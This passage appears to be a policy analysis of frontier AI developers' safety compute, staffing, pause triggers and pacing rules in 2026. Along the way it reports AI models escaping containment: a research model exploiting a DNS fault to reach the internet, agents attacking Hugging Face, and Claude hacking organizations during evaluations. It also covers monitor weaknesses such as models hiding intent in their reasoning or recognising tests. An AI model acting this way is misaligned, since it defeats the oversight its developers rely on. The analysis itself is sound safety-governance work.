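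The 25% rule is far stricter than the one-third figure, despite the lower percentage, because it would give safety five-sixths of the compute that does not serve customers. At Anthropic, safety's share of all compute would rise nearly sixfold, from a rough estimate of 4.4% to 25%, and capability research would lose most of the compute it has now. The rule would bring L forward and push T back.

The customer minimum lets companies keep earning revenue while they do less research. It also creates a loophole, because a developer could have an outside firm use its models to generate training data and then take the data back. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on customer data.

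The harder problem is stopping a company from relabeling capability research as safety research. The AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could tell them apart, since most research is probably a mixture and the company knows far more about it. It proposes that companies publish the research they do with their safety compute. A company that used this compute to improve its models would then fund the work alone and share the results with every competitor, so it would have little reason to try. Auditors would only need to check that the company had published the work.

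Publication also has drawbacks. A company might keep its best production code out of safety experiments to avoid revealing it, and people would then learn less from the research about the models that matter. Any advance in capability would reach all of the company's rivals at once, which could bring T forward across the industry. The AI Futures Project would start with a minimum of around 5%, low enough that companies could use all of it on capabilities without doing great harm. Companies could withhold some code, such as code that reveals a model's architecture, and safety researchers could ask auditors to approve further redactions. If the arrangement produced safety research without much capability progress, the government would raise the minimum to 25%.

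The starting level is close to the 4.4% that Anthropic may already spend, so the main change for Anthropic would be having to publish. The AI Futures Project wants the government and companies to begin with a pilot at 5 to 20%. It would apply the full minimums around the point it calls Automated Coder, when a company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI. Its team members' median dates for that point range from 2027 to 2030.

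So far the US government has asked for much less. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, six AI and chip companies committed to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models. Gan points out that the accord sets no amount of compute for safety research and does not address which other use of compute should be reduced to make room for it.

### Who should give up the compute

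A developer that moves chips to safety research has to take them from serving customers or from capability research. Gan, of Texas A&M University, built an economic model to compare the two sources.

The model follows one company from the Automated Coder point until its AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. At full speed this takes 18 months. The company's compute doubles every six months, and 50% of it goes to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. In the model, people have a 75% chance of permanently losing control of AI along the way. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from an illustrative example by the AI Futures Project, and also ran the model with a 25% chance.

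Risk in the model depends on the hazard, which is the chance of catastrophe per month if none has happened yet:

hazard = (state risk + step risk × pace of progress) × e^(−S)

State risk is the danger of operating AI at a given capability level for a month, which arises because the AI has repeated chances to cause harm. Step risk is the danger of each gain in capability, however slowly it comes. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and every addition of 0.69 to S halves all later hazard. If H is the total hazard over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

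Taking compute from customer services leaves the arrival date of every new capability unchanged, but customers get less service in the meantime. Taking it from capability research slows progress, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level. However, the company is then exposed to the state risk at each level for longer, and customers wait longer for better models. Gan compares the two sources by measuring the services lost under each. In the main case, customers may lose at most 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth, and no capability may arrive more than a year late.

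Within those limits, the company could raise safety's share of its compute from 5% to 14.8% throughout the period by taking the difference entirely from customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 58%. Concentrating the extra safety compute early would reduce the chance further for the same loss to customers. In the best schedule Gan found that takes compute only from customers, the company starts with more than a third of its compute in safety and tapers to 5% by the halfway point in capability, which brings the chance down to 51%. Safety knowledge gained at the start provides protection for the rest of the period, and customers lose less from each share of compute taken early because the company has fewer chips and weaker models then.

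If the chance at full speed is 25%, the same approach lowers it to 14%. This fall and the one from 75% to 51% both come from cutting H by about 49%. The fall from 75% looks more impressive mainly because there was more risk to remove.

Whether the compute for extra safety work should come only from customers or also from capability research depends on what happens to the research chips after the 18 months. If those chips can serve customers straight away, customers lose a lot of compute with every month of delay, so the extra safety work should use compute taken from customers. If the chips can't, delay does little harm, and capability research should give up some compute too. In the main case, the answer changes when customers would end up with 63.5% of all compute.

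But the main case assumes that capability research takes 50% of compute. When its share exceeds 64%, taking a little from it causes so little delay that it becomes the better source whatever happens to the chips afterward. According to Anthropic's accounts, up to 73% or more of its compute spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers, and Gan concludes that such a company should take extra safety compute from capability research. The 73% includes free users and internal use, so the true research share could be below 64%. Still, the best-known result, the fall from 75% to 51%, comes from a policy of taking the compute from customers, which is probably the wrong choice for Anthropic under Gan's own rule.

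The model also suggests that a company could move compute from capability research to safety research without losing its lead. If the freed chips can't be used to serve customers, the best constant policy cuts capability research from 50% of compute to about 41% and delays the most advanced AI by 1.2 months. Halving the capability research share would delay it by only about four months, because the pace of progress rises with the square root of research compute and total compute keeps growing. A company with a three-month lead, the typical guess in Kokotajlo's audience, could make the smaller cut and stay ahead.

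All of these results depend on how productive safety research is, which Gan had to assume. The model sets its productivity so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk from 75% to 40%, and Gan acknowledges that this choice makes safety research productive. In one pessimistic variant, safety research is less productive, its findings carry over only partly to stronger models, and it also speeds up capability research. In that variant, a constant policy under the same limit on lost services lowers the chance of catastrophe from 98.6% to 98.1%. In another, the danger continues after the 18 months, and the chance falls from 99.98% to 99.25%. The model is more useful for deciding where the compute should come from and when to use it than as evidence that using it will work.

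### The people doing the work

Compute is of little use to a safety team that has lost its researchers. Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people at the company had worked on the safety of future AGI systems and that about 16 were left by August 2024. Those who left included both leaders of the Superalignment team and John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. Kokotajlo described people "individually giving up" as OpenAI turned toward products, though he could not speak for all of them.

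OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team after Leike left, and it broke up Brundage's AGI Readiness team when he left that October. Some of the remaining researchers continued similar projects on other teams, and other employees worked on the safety of current models, so the 16 were never OpenAI's whole safety staff. The company told Goldman that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems".

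Safety staff have continued to leave. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner has left Google DeepMind and is now a visiting engineer at the research organization FAR.AI, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *AI in the AM* (2026). David Robinson, who led work on safety transparency at OpenAI, left after more than three years. In an Atlantic essay summarized in Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he wrote that OpenAI fixes problems only after they appear. He wanted the industry to learn from nuclear engineering and aviation, which build in redundancy so that no single failure leads to disaster. A company could double its safety staff without fixing this problem if the new people also spent their time reacting to incidents.

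Current headcounts that allow a fair comparison between companies are hard to find. xAI, Elon Musk's AI developer, is at the bottom of the range. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. The same index suggests that even the leading companies' teams are far from sufficient. Its panel of seven outside experts gave no company more than a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans and research for avoiding catastrophe. Anthropic and OpenAI both received that grade.

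Anthropic made the largest recent change on November 30, 2026, when it said it was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, including some of its senior technical team leaders, and delaying the training of its next model (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). It had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from pretraining, inference (running finished models) and reinforcement learning (training models by trial and error).

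Moving people out of those teams helps more than hiring the same number from outside, because it also takes them off the work that makes models more capable. If 100 engineers stop improving training methods and start testing safeguards, L should come sooner and T somewhat later. The transfer also shows that Anthropic thinks many of its capability researchers can do useful safety work, which weakens the common argument that safety teams can't grow for lack of qualified people.

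The transfer of 100 people doesn't show what share of Anthropic's technical staff will work on safety, because that also depends on how many technical staff it has and how many already worked on safety. It is also unclear how the 100 will divide their time. Mathur reports that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its systems, is replacing outside software with its own and has built restricted computing clusters to protect its most sensitive models. These measures would make it harder for hackers or a rogue model to steal an advanced system, which is necessary for readiness. But Hubinger's complaint was that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence, and fixing security flaws would not by itself produce one.

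### Whether a share can measure readiness

A developer that adopted a minimum share of resources for safety would first have to decide which work counts. Alignment research, security, monitoring and protection against misuse all reduce risk, but they address different dangers. A company worried about superintelligence could meet a 25% minimum with work on current products and still make little progress on the problem its own researchers consider unsolved. A useful minimum would therefore need separate amounts for separate problems, or at least a separate amount for those the company says it can't yet solve.

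Some safety research also makes AI more capable. Training models on people's ratings of their answers, which Christiano helped to invent, began as alignment research and became central to making chatbots useful. Anthropic's counting rule classes work split evenly between safety and capability as capability work. That is prudent for reporting, but a legal minimum based on the rule would discourage such work. The harm from these capability gains may be modest. In one variant of Gan's model, where safety compute also advances capability, a constant customer-funded policy still lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58.7%, within about a point of the result without that side effect.

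Companies may also struggle to use much more compute for safety. In Gan's model, half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, for instance because staff can study models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the compute it gets. Raising safety's share of compute from 5% to 25%, as the AI Futures Project wants, would therefore speed up learning by only about 62%. The square root is an assumption, but it fits the familiar pattern of teams running their most informative experiments first.

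Developers could ease this limit by using compute to run AI agents that do safety work. Soni reports that in August, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time. More of them could work on safety without a long search for recruits. People would still have to judge the results. The quality of alignment research is often hard to score, and models that cheat to get high scores are poorly suited to such research. A developer with spare compute could also donate it to outside safety nonprofits, which the AI Futures Project would count toward the minimum.

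Besides funding research, a developer can accept extra cost or lower performance in return for a safer system, which is called a safety tax. *five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, an essay by a contributor to Plan A, argues that relevant safety effort and a "payable safety tax" are more important goals of a slowdown than time alone. OpenAI's 20% overhead for monitoring is one such tax. The AI Futures Project gives a more extreme example, in which companies agree to use algorithms that are safer but ten times less efficient. That might reduce risk more than any research program, but it would not increase the share of compute that a company reports as safety research.

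These difficulties are a reason to tie the amount to the level of risk instead of fixing it in advance. IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes that the government identify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have an incentive to move people and compute from that research into spreading existing AI more widely, making automated research safer, or helping society withstand the effects. In the long term, the AI Futures Project would prefer a limit on risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. Independent assessors would estimate the risk, and each company would choose its own mix of research, safety taxes and delay to stay below the limit.

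A developer that has stated a risk limit can work out roughly how much its safety work must reduce the hazard. In Gan's formula, lowering the chance of catastrophe from P to r requires dividing the total hazard H by ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − r). Getting to 1% would require making H about 29 times smaller if the chance starts at 25%, and about 138 times smaller if it starts at 75%.

The front-loaded policy that lowers the risk from 75% to 51% only cuts H by about half. When Gan allowed customers to lose up to 69% of their services over the period, and capability research also contributed compute, the best policy still left a 14.5% chance of catastrophe, with H at about one-ninth of its value at 75% risk. Under these assumptions, a developer could not meet a 1% limit by reallocating compute within the 12 months of delay that Gan allows, and would have to be willing to stop for longer.

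## Conditions that would oblige a developer to pause

A pause trigger is a condition, stated in advance, that obliges a developer to stop training a model, using it internally or releasing it. Writing one early helps because the people who decide later may be under pressure to continue, with a nearly finished model, impatient customers and a rival close behind.

A complete trigger has five parts:

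- an indicator, which is whatever the developer watches, such as a model's score on a test of hacking ability or a breach of the company's own security
- a threshold, the level of the indicator at which the obligation begins
- an action that has to stop, which may be training, use inside the company, release to customers, or all of them
- a decider, the person or group who rules on whether the developer has crossed the threshold
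- a lifting condition, the evidence that allows work to resume

The choice of action matters because withholding a release keeps a dangerous model away from criminals but doesn't stop it from misbehaving inside the company that trained it. The condition for lifting the pause connects the trigger to readiness by testing whether the developer has reached L. Without that condition, the company can end the pause before it is ready.

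### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It was concerned that the last stage of AGI development might become a race without time for precautions. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed in the next two years, according to the text kept by AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents.

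The OpenAI clause is unusual because a forecast alone can trigger it. If a rival's chance of building AGI within two years reached 50%, OpenAI would put its people and computing power behind that rival, which is more drastic than pausing. This could greatly reduce risk. In the earlier racing example, two hurried companies created a combined 40% chance of catastrophe. If the careless company had joined the careful one, the hurry would have ended and the risk would have been 20%.

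But the clause doesn't specify who decides whether it applies. OpenAI would presumably judge for itself how close the rival was and whether it was safety-conscious, so it could avoid the obligation by rating its competitors poorly or its own lead highly. The timeline would be harder to dispute, because OpenAI's own target date for building an AI researcher, March 2028, is less than two years away, and it can't easily claim that no rival could be equally close.

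It is doubtful that the promise still stands. It survived OpenAI's corporate restructuring along with the rest of the Charter, according to Not For Private Gain, a campaign that scrutinized the restructuring. In April 2026, however, OpenAI published new principles that left it out, and Euronews (2026) concluded that the company would no longer step aside. The omission is not quite a withdrawal, but OpenAI had a good opportunity to repeat the promise if it meant to keep it. Willison (2026) traced the history of another commitment tied to AGI and found that it appeared to end on April 27. This contract term would have voided Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI.

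### What Anthropic removed from its policy

Anthropic's trigger for a pause depended on capabilities, not on dates. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of September 2023 set out AI Safety Levels, which required stricter safeguards for more dangerous capabilities. Anthropic wrote, as quoted by PC Gamer, that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if capabilities outran its ability to comply. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless measures were in place to keep the risks acceptable.

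Anthropic's 2023 policy came close to a complete trigger for a pause. It used tests of dangerous capabilities as the indicator, set a threshold for each level, and allowed a pause to end once that level's safeguards were in place. Its main weakness was that Anthropic had left the higher levels largely undefined. The company promised in 2023 to define the fourth level by the time it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections but without the detailed warning signs it had promised for the fourth level, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

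The pause commitment also had an exception, which widened over time, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. From the second version of the policy on, Anthropic could loosen them if another developer was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

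Version 3.0, published on February 24, 2026, dropped the commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps the same structure.

| Version | What Anthropic said about pausing | Effect of rivals' conduct |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | The policy "implicitly requires" a temporary pause if safety procedures fall behind | Anthropic may loosen its rules in an extreme emergency |
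| 2.2, May 2025 | It will not train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards | It may lower its safeguards if a rival is about to cross a threshold without equivalent ones |
| 3.4, July 2026 | It "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer | It must delay only if it has a clear lead or its rivals are also careful |

Anthropic (2026) explained the change in its announcement of version 3.0. Its thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't establish that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic had hoped that crossing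 a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the evidence was too unclear to persuade them.

The company also pointed to a political climate hostile to regulation, and to safeguards it could not build alone. Its example was the highest security standard defined by the research organization RAND, which is meant to stop the most capable state hackers. RAND considers meeting that standard "currently not possible". Williams and Freund add that a company has a motive not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold if doing so triggers a very expensive obligation.

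A pause commitment has an effect only when a company can't meet the safety standard in time, so being unable to meet it is, on its face, a reason to pause rather than to drop the commitment. Anthropic's argument from impossible safeguards therefore also depends on the claim that pausing alone would leave the world no safer. Anthropic makes that claim in version 3.4, where it argues that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace.

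Opinion on the change is divided. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word, and that some of them now regard any AI company's safety commitments as worthless. Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first, because a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and a published report admitting unacceptable risk would not cause the same alarm. They came to prefer an honest retreat to a promise that Anthropic probably would not have kept. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility in November, when the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin listed it among his criticisms of the company. But an advance commitment works by removing flexibility, so the same defense could be used to justify dropping almost any trigger.

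### Obligations that depend on rivals

Version 3.4 still requires Anthropic to delay development and deployment in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the automated-research threshold. Anthropic said in November that it had met this threshold.

If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it must delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This obligation ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it must match their overall level of risk reduction and delay until it does.

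Neither rule covers a careless rival close behind, which is the situation people at Anthropic describe when they defend racing. In that situation, Anthropic would have to explain in a public report why it was going ahead, and its board would have to approve, but it would have no duty to delay. This gap matters now because several companies are training comparable models, so probably neither rule applies, even though Anthropic says the threshold is meant to capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement. Meeting the threshold does commit Anthropic to other measures, including ambitious security research and comprehensive records of its AI development. The company is also considering a change to the policy that would preserve human control over the development of frontier models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

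OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before deployment for a model with High capability, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm. A model with Critical capability, which could open up new routes, also needs them during development. OpenAI can relax these requirements in response to a careless rival, but says it would still keep its own safeguards more protective.

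If two companies are each strict only if the other is, both being strict is a stable outcome, but so is both being lax. The outcome depends on where they start and how much each knows about the other. Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and relax them if rivals were careless, but now starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals are careful or far behind. This change makes the lax outcome more likely when companies know little about each other, and Anthropic concedes that it will often not know enough to tell which of its rules applies.

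In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own as they approached their red lines, with some citing conditions about competitors. Its reviewers wrote that a "moving goalpost" had undermined safety frameworks generally. They couldn't tell which body within Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without its executives' agreement. Their main request about Meta's framework was for measurable thresholds. Semafor reports that Google DeepMind's chief executive, like Amodei, had suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

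Company leaders have offered a joint pause instead. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. The institute objected that these offers applied only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on the same verifiable terms. The offers also didn't define what would trigger the pause, what would lift it or who would adjudicate. OpenAI's position on fully autonomous recursive self-improvement is similarly incomplete. The company wrote that nobody should pursue it "unless and until it can be done safely", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, but a rule would need a test of safety and someone to apply it.

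On November 30, OpenAI proposed that developers adopt common limits on capability, measured partly by how well a model predicts text, and pass the first limit only if they can reliably monitor the model's behavior (Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). The proposal supplies two of the missing parts, an indicator and a condition for lifting a pause. Competing companies would still need an adjudicator they all trusted.

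### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

Meanwhile, OpenAI had twice stopped part of its frontier work. The August pause followed the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July, and early evidence that Astra, a model then in development, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes several separate stoppages:

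- Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed each type of work before letting it resume.
- On August 7 it decided that Astra might be Critical and imposed its strictest security requirements. A significant share of Astra work was still on hold on August 18.
- It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks.
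- It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, while smaller runs tested the safeguards and the model's behavior.

Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that the Astra work was to resume only after it met the stricter security controls. This comes close to a working trigger, and it took effect when OpenAI only suspected that it had crossed the threshold. During the two-week pause, OpenAI attacked and strengthened its own research systems and extended its monitoring. The end of the pause is harder to assess, because OpenAI wanted "more evidence of alignment" for the largest run but did not state how much would be enough.

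OpenAI also created a smaller trigger for everyday use. Its monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the alert concerns an apparent breach of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the run if they can't. Agents working quickly and in large numbers can do a lot in an hour. The monitors also rely partly on a model's written reasoning, which doesn't always reflect its real aims. Pachocki, the chief scientist, told Fortune (2026) that the company had designed its training to reduce the chance of models learning to hide their intentions in that reasoning.

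In August, Anthropic responded that its safeguards prevent the kind of misbehavior that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This was a bold claim, because Anthropic had disclosed on July 30 that Claude hacked three organizations during evaluations, as KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* recounts. In November, Anthropic delayed its next training run by at least six weeks.

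OpenAI's new protections failed within about a month. On September 20, a research model in training exploited a fault in the DNS settings, which translate web addresses into network locations, and gained limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the model had used its access to reach another company's chatbot. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had kept a few internet connections for services such as logging and authentication. AI agents that OpenAI sent to attack those services found weaknesses in almost every one.

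OpenAI resumed training on October 1 without live internet access, after software patches and tighter network restrictions. Models now practice on an offline collection of web pages. OpenAI has also built a control that stops a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. It will restore wider access when better safeguards "justify" it, but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company did not describe those safeguards.

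The two halts in training lasted about 25 days in total. In the earlier worked example, a one-year delay lowered the chance of reaching AGI unready by 14 percentage points, so 25 days would lower it by about one point if the effect is proportional. The pauses probably helped more than that, because they let OpenAI find and fix specific vulnerabilities that a capable model could have exploited again. They also show that a frontier developer can stop major training runs at short notice. But OpenAI decided when to stop and when it had done enough, and outsiders had no published standard for checking either decision.

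### Safety cases as a condition for proceeding

OpenAI is now trying to reverse the burden of proof. Under an ordinary trigger, work continues until someone shows that it is dangerous. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and work stops without one. The indicator is the quality of the argument, so an unconvincing argument is also enough to cause a pause.

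OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because complex new behavior emerges at each level of capability.

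OpenAI's guidelines say developers should track how often models recognize that they are being tested, and set levels at which this blocks a run, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Developers should also keep records of agents' activity that nobody can alter, and have versions of the model in training attack its own containment. ITHome's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run. The run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a model could meet them and still need separate checks before anyone used it.

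OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, use by employees and external release, and requires a safety review before the model advances to the next stage. The reviews rely on different evidence at each stage. During training, OpenAI does not yet trust the model's alignment, so it depends mostly on isolation and monitoring. Models used by employees have wider access to real systems, so alignment and other controls matter more. The process has delayed at least one product, GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI says it has held back because more time was needed to meet its standards.

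A review before employees use a model also covers dangers inside the company, which a trigger tied to public release would miss. OpenAI has not set a numerical threshold for these reviews, such as the highest acceptable chance of catastrophe, so two reviewers could agree on all the evidence in a safety case and still disagree about whether the model should advance.

### Cost, measurement and time

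Critics of pause triggers worry most about losing ground to rivals. Anthropic's share-sale documents suggest that it has the same worry. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from them that Anthropic will bring in embedded evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. OpenAI has also cited the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for common standards.

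Pausing can shrink a developer's lead. Amodei says that Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger protections against hacking. He thinks the delay probably used up a significant part of a lead of several months. Yet Anthropic stayed among the leading developers, and its partners used the models during the delay to strengthen their defenses. OpenAI's experience is also weak evidence that a developer can survive a short pause. Its August pause and most of its September pause fell in the third quarter, when Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI, but customers in that quarter were using models that OpenAI had already trained. A year-long pause could do far more damage, but developers can start with triggers for short pauses of limited scope.

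Measurement is a harder problem, as the threshold for automated research shows. In 2025 Anthropic had one threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and another for a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Version 3.0 kept only the higher threshold and defined it as doubling the 2018–2024 pace of progress. Anthropic revised it in April and again in July, when it acknowledged that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". Some of these changes reflect honest learning. But a company that rewrites a threshold as its models approach it can always stay below it, and dropping the lower threshold also ended Anthropic's commitment to produce an affirmative safety case at that level.

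A developer that is unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold can act as if it has. Anthropic did this when it applied its third-level safeguards, and OpenAI did it with Astra. This approach causes some unnecessary pauses. A developer can also use specific events as triggers, since it is much easier to confirm that a model reached the internet without permission than to estimate its ability to build a weapon. But these triggers work only after something has gone wrong, so they suit failures that are likely to begin with small, recoverable incidents. They offer little protection against a model that behaves well until it can do serious harm.

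Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued in 2025 that companies are unlikely to produce strong safety cases if timelines are short. Recent admissions support his conclusion. OpenAI regards full safety cases as an aspiration, and Anthropic considers some of the necessary security impossible for one company to achieve. Safety cases also get harder to make as models improve. For a weak model, a developer can argue that it lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe. For a stronger one, the developer has to show that the model would not try to cause a catastrophe or could not succeed if it tried. Anthropic anticipates in its policy that by the time AI automates research, AI systems may be doing much of the analysis behind the safety case and may be able to manipulate the evidence.

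If Greenblatt is right, a rule that requires a strong safety case would force a long pause shortly before the most dangerous models arrive. Supporters can reply that this is the purpose of the rule, since a company that can't explain why its model is safe isn't ready to build it. But a company under competitive pressure would be more likely to lower the standard than to stop for years, which is a reason to write the standard down before anyone needs it. In the meantime, even a weak safety case can be useful if it reveals a flaw the developer can fix, as the tests during OpenAI's September pause did.

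### An example of a complete trigger

The following rule is an illustration, and no company has adopted it. The numbers are starting points for argument.

1. The rule takes effect if a model gains access to the internet or another computer system by a route that its operators did not authorize. It also takes effect if the company's monitors miss any of 300 staged sabotage attempts in a monthly test, or if the company or its outside assessor estimates that AI has helped its models to improve at 1.8 times the baseline pace or faster.
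2. Within an hour, the company stops training the model and any more capable one, stops using them for AI research, and postpones their release. Customers keep the models they already have. Safety tests may continue on isolated computers.
3. The company's head of safety and its outside assessor can each declare that the rule has taken effect. If they disagree, work stops.
4. Work resumes when both accept a written safety case. It must identify the cause and show that the company has fixed it, and it must report two weeks of attacks by the company's strongest models without an escape. If the cause was rapid progress, it must also show that the safeguards would hold for the models that the company expects to have a year later.
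5. If a less careful rival is about to overtake it, the company may resume after 90 days without an accepted safety case. It must first publish its estimate of the risk and any objections from the head of safety or the assessor.
6. The company announces each pause and its cause within a week.

The test uses 300 staged attempts because monitors that missed 1% of attempts would have only about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of catching them all. A perfect result would be good evidence that the true miss rate is below 1%, if the staged attempts resemble real ones and the model doesn't recognize the test. Even monitors that missed only one attempt in 1,000 would fail about 26% of the time, or roughly three times a year. A larger test that allowed a few misses would produce fewer of these false alarms.

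Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to stop after the Hugging Face attack in July and again on September 20. Anthropic would have had to stop by August, when METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the company's private figures. Anthropic could have invoked the fifth clause in November, after the 90 days had passed. It would then have had to publish its own estimate of the danger while it was selling shares to the public.

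## Limits on the pace of development

Pacing means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability without halting development. Unlike a pause trigger, which has no effect until something sets it off, pacing doesn't depend on anyone noticing a danger in time. According to the AI Futures Project, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter in the summer of 2026 asking the US government to support international work on the tools for pacing.

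Deciding what to slow is harder. According to Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism*, Boaz Barak of OpenAI thinks people can keep control of AI only with a cap on the rate of progress, but he doesn't know a good way to set one. Current proposals would limit which models a company uses for research, when it starts a training run, how much compute it uses for research, or how capable its models become.

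### Waiting periods

A waiting period is a fixed time after training during which a developer may not use a new model to build more capable ones. The developer's researchers must keep using the previous model, which weakens the feedback behind recursive self-improvement.

Amodei's proposal, which Lifland quotes, would make this wait a legal requirement. It would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on its own. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic's wait applies to models that advance the frontier, but the company may still use a new model for safety and security research during that time, once it has confirmed that internal use is safe. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* links the difference between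 14 and 60 days to investor pressure to keep releasing models. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen its wait.

Waiting to use a new model usually delays progress by less than the length of the wait, because research continues with the older model. Suppose the new model would make research *k* times as fast as the old one. A wait of *w* days then sets the company back by *w* × (1 − 1/*k*) days. If the wait is 75 days and the new model would speed up research by 30%, the company loses about 17 days. If the new model would double the speed, it loses 37.5 days. The company loses time again with each later model it waits to use.

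Waiting periods might win over sceptics because, according to the formula, they slow development little if AI adds little to research, and slow it most in a rapid acceleration, when extra time is most useful. The AI Futures Project, which in August suggested a wait of about nine months, lists two more advantages. The wait delays the point at which a model can sabotage research or train its successor to share its aims. It also makes it likely that the public will get a new model before the company uses it for its own research, which gives society longer to react.

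A company could evade the rule in several ways. Amodei's version applies to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer could make many improvements, each too small to count as significant. It could use a model before training officially ends, unless the rule covers unfinished models too. It could also call its capability work safety research. In Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critic of Anthropic objects that the company decides for itself which work counts as safety and which as capability. The AI Futures Project would have auditors look at what the models are doing. If companies abused the exemption for safety research, it would drop the exemption, and safety researchers would also have to work with older models.

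### Anthropic's delayed training run

Anthropic has also moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said that no security incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if its safety work was not good enough by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The company is moving staff to safety projects and using the time to protect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and revise its training data and reinforcement learning tasks.

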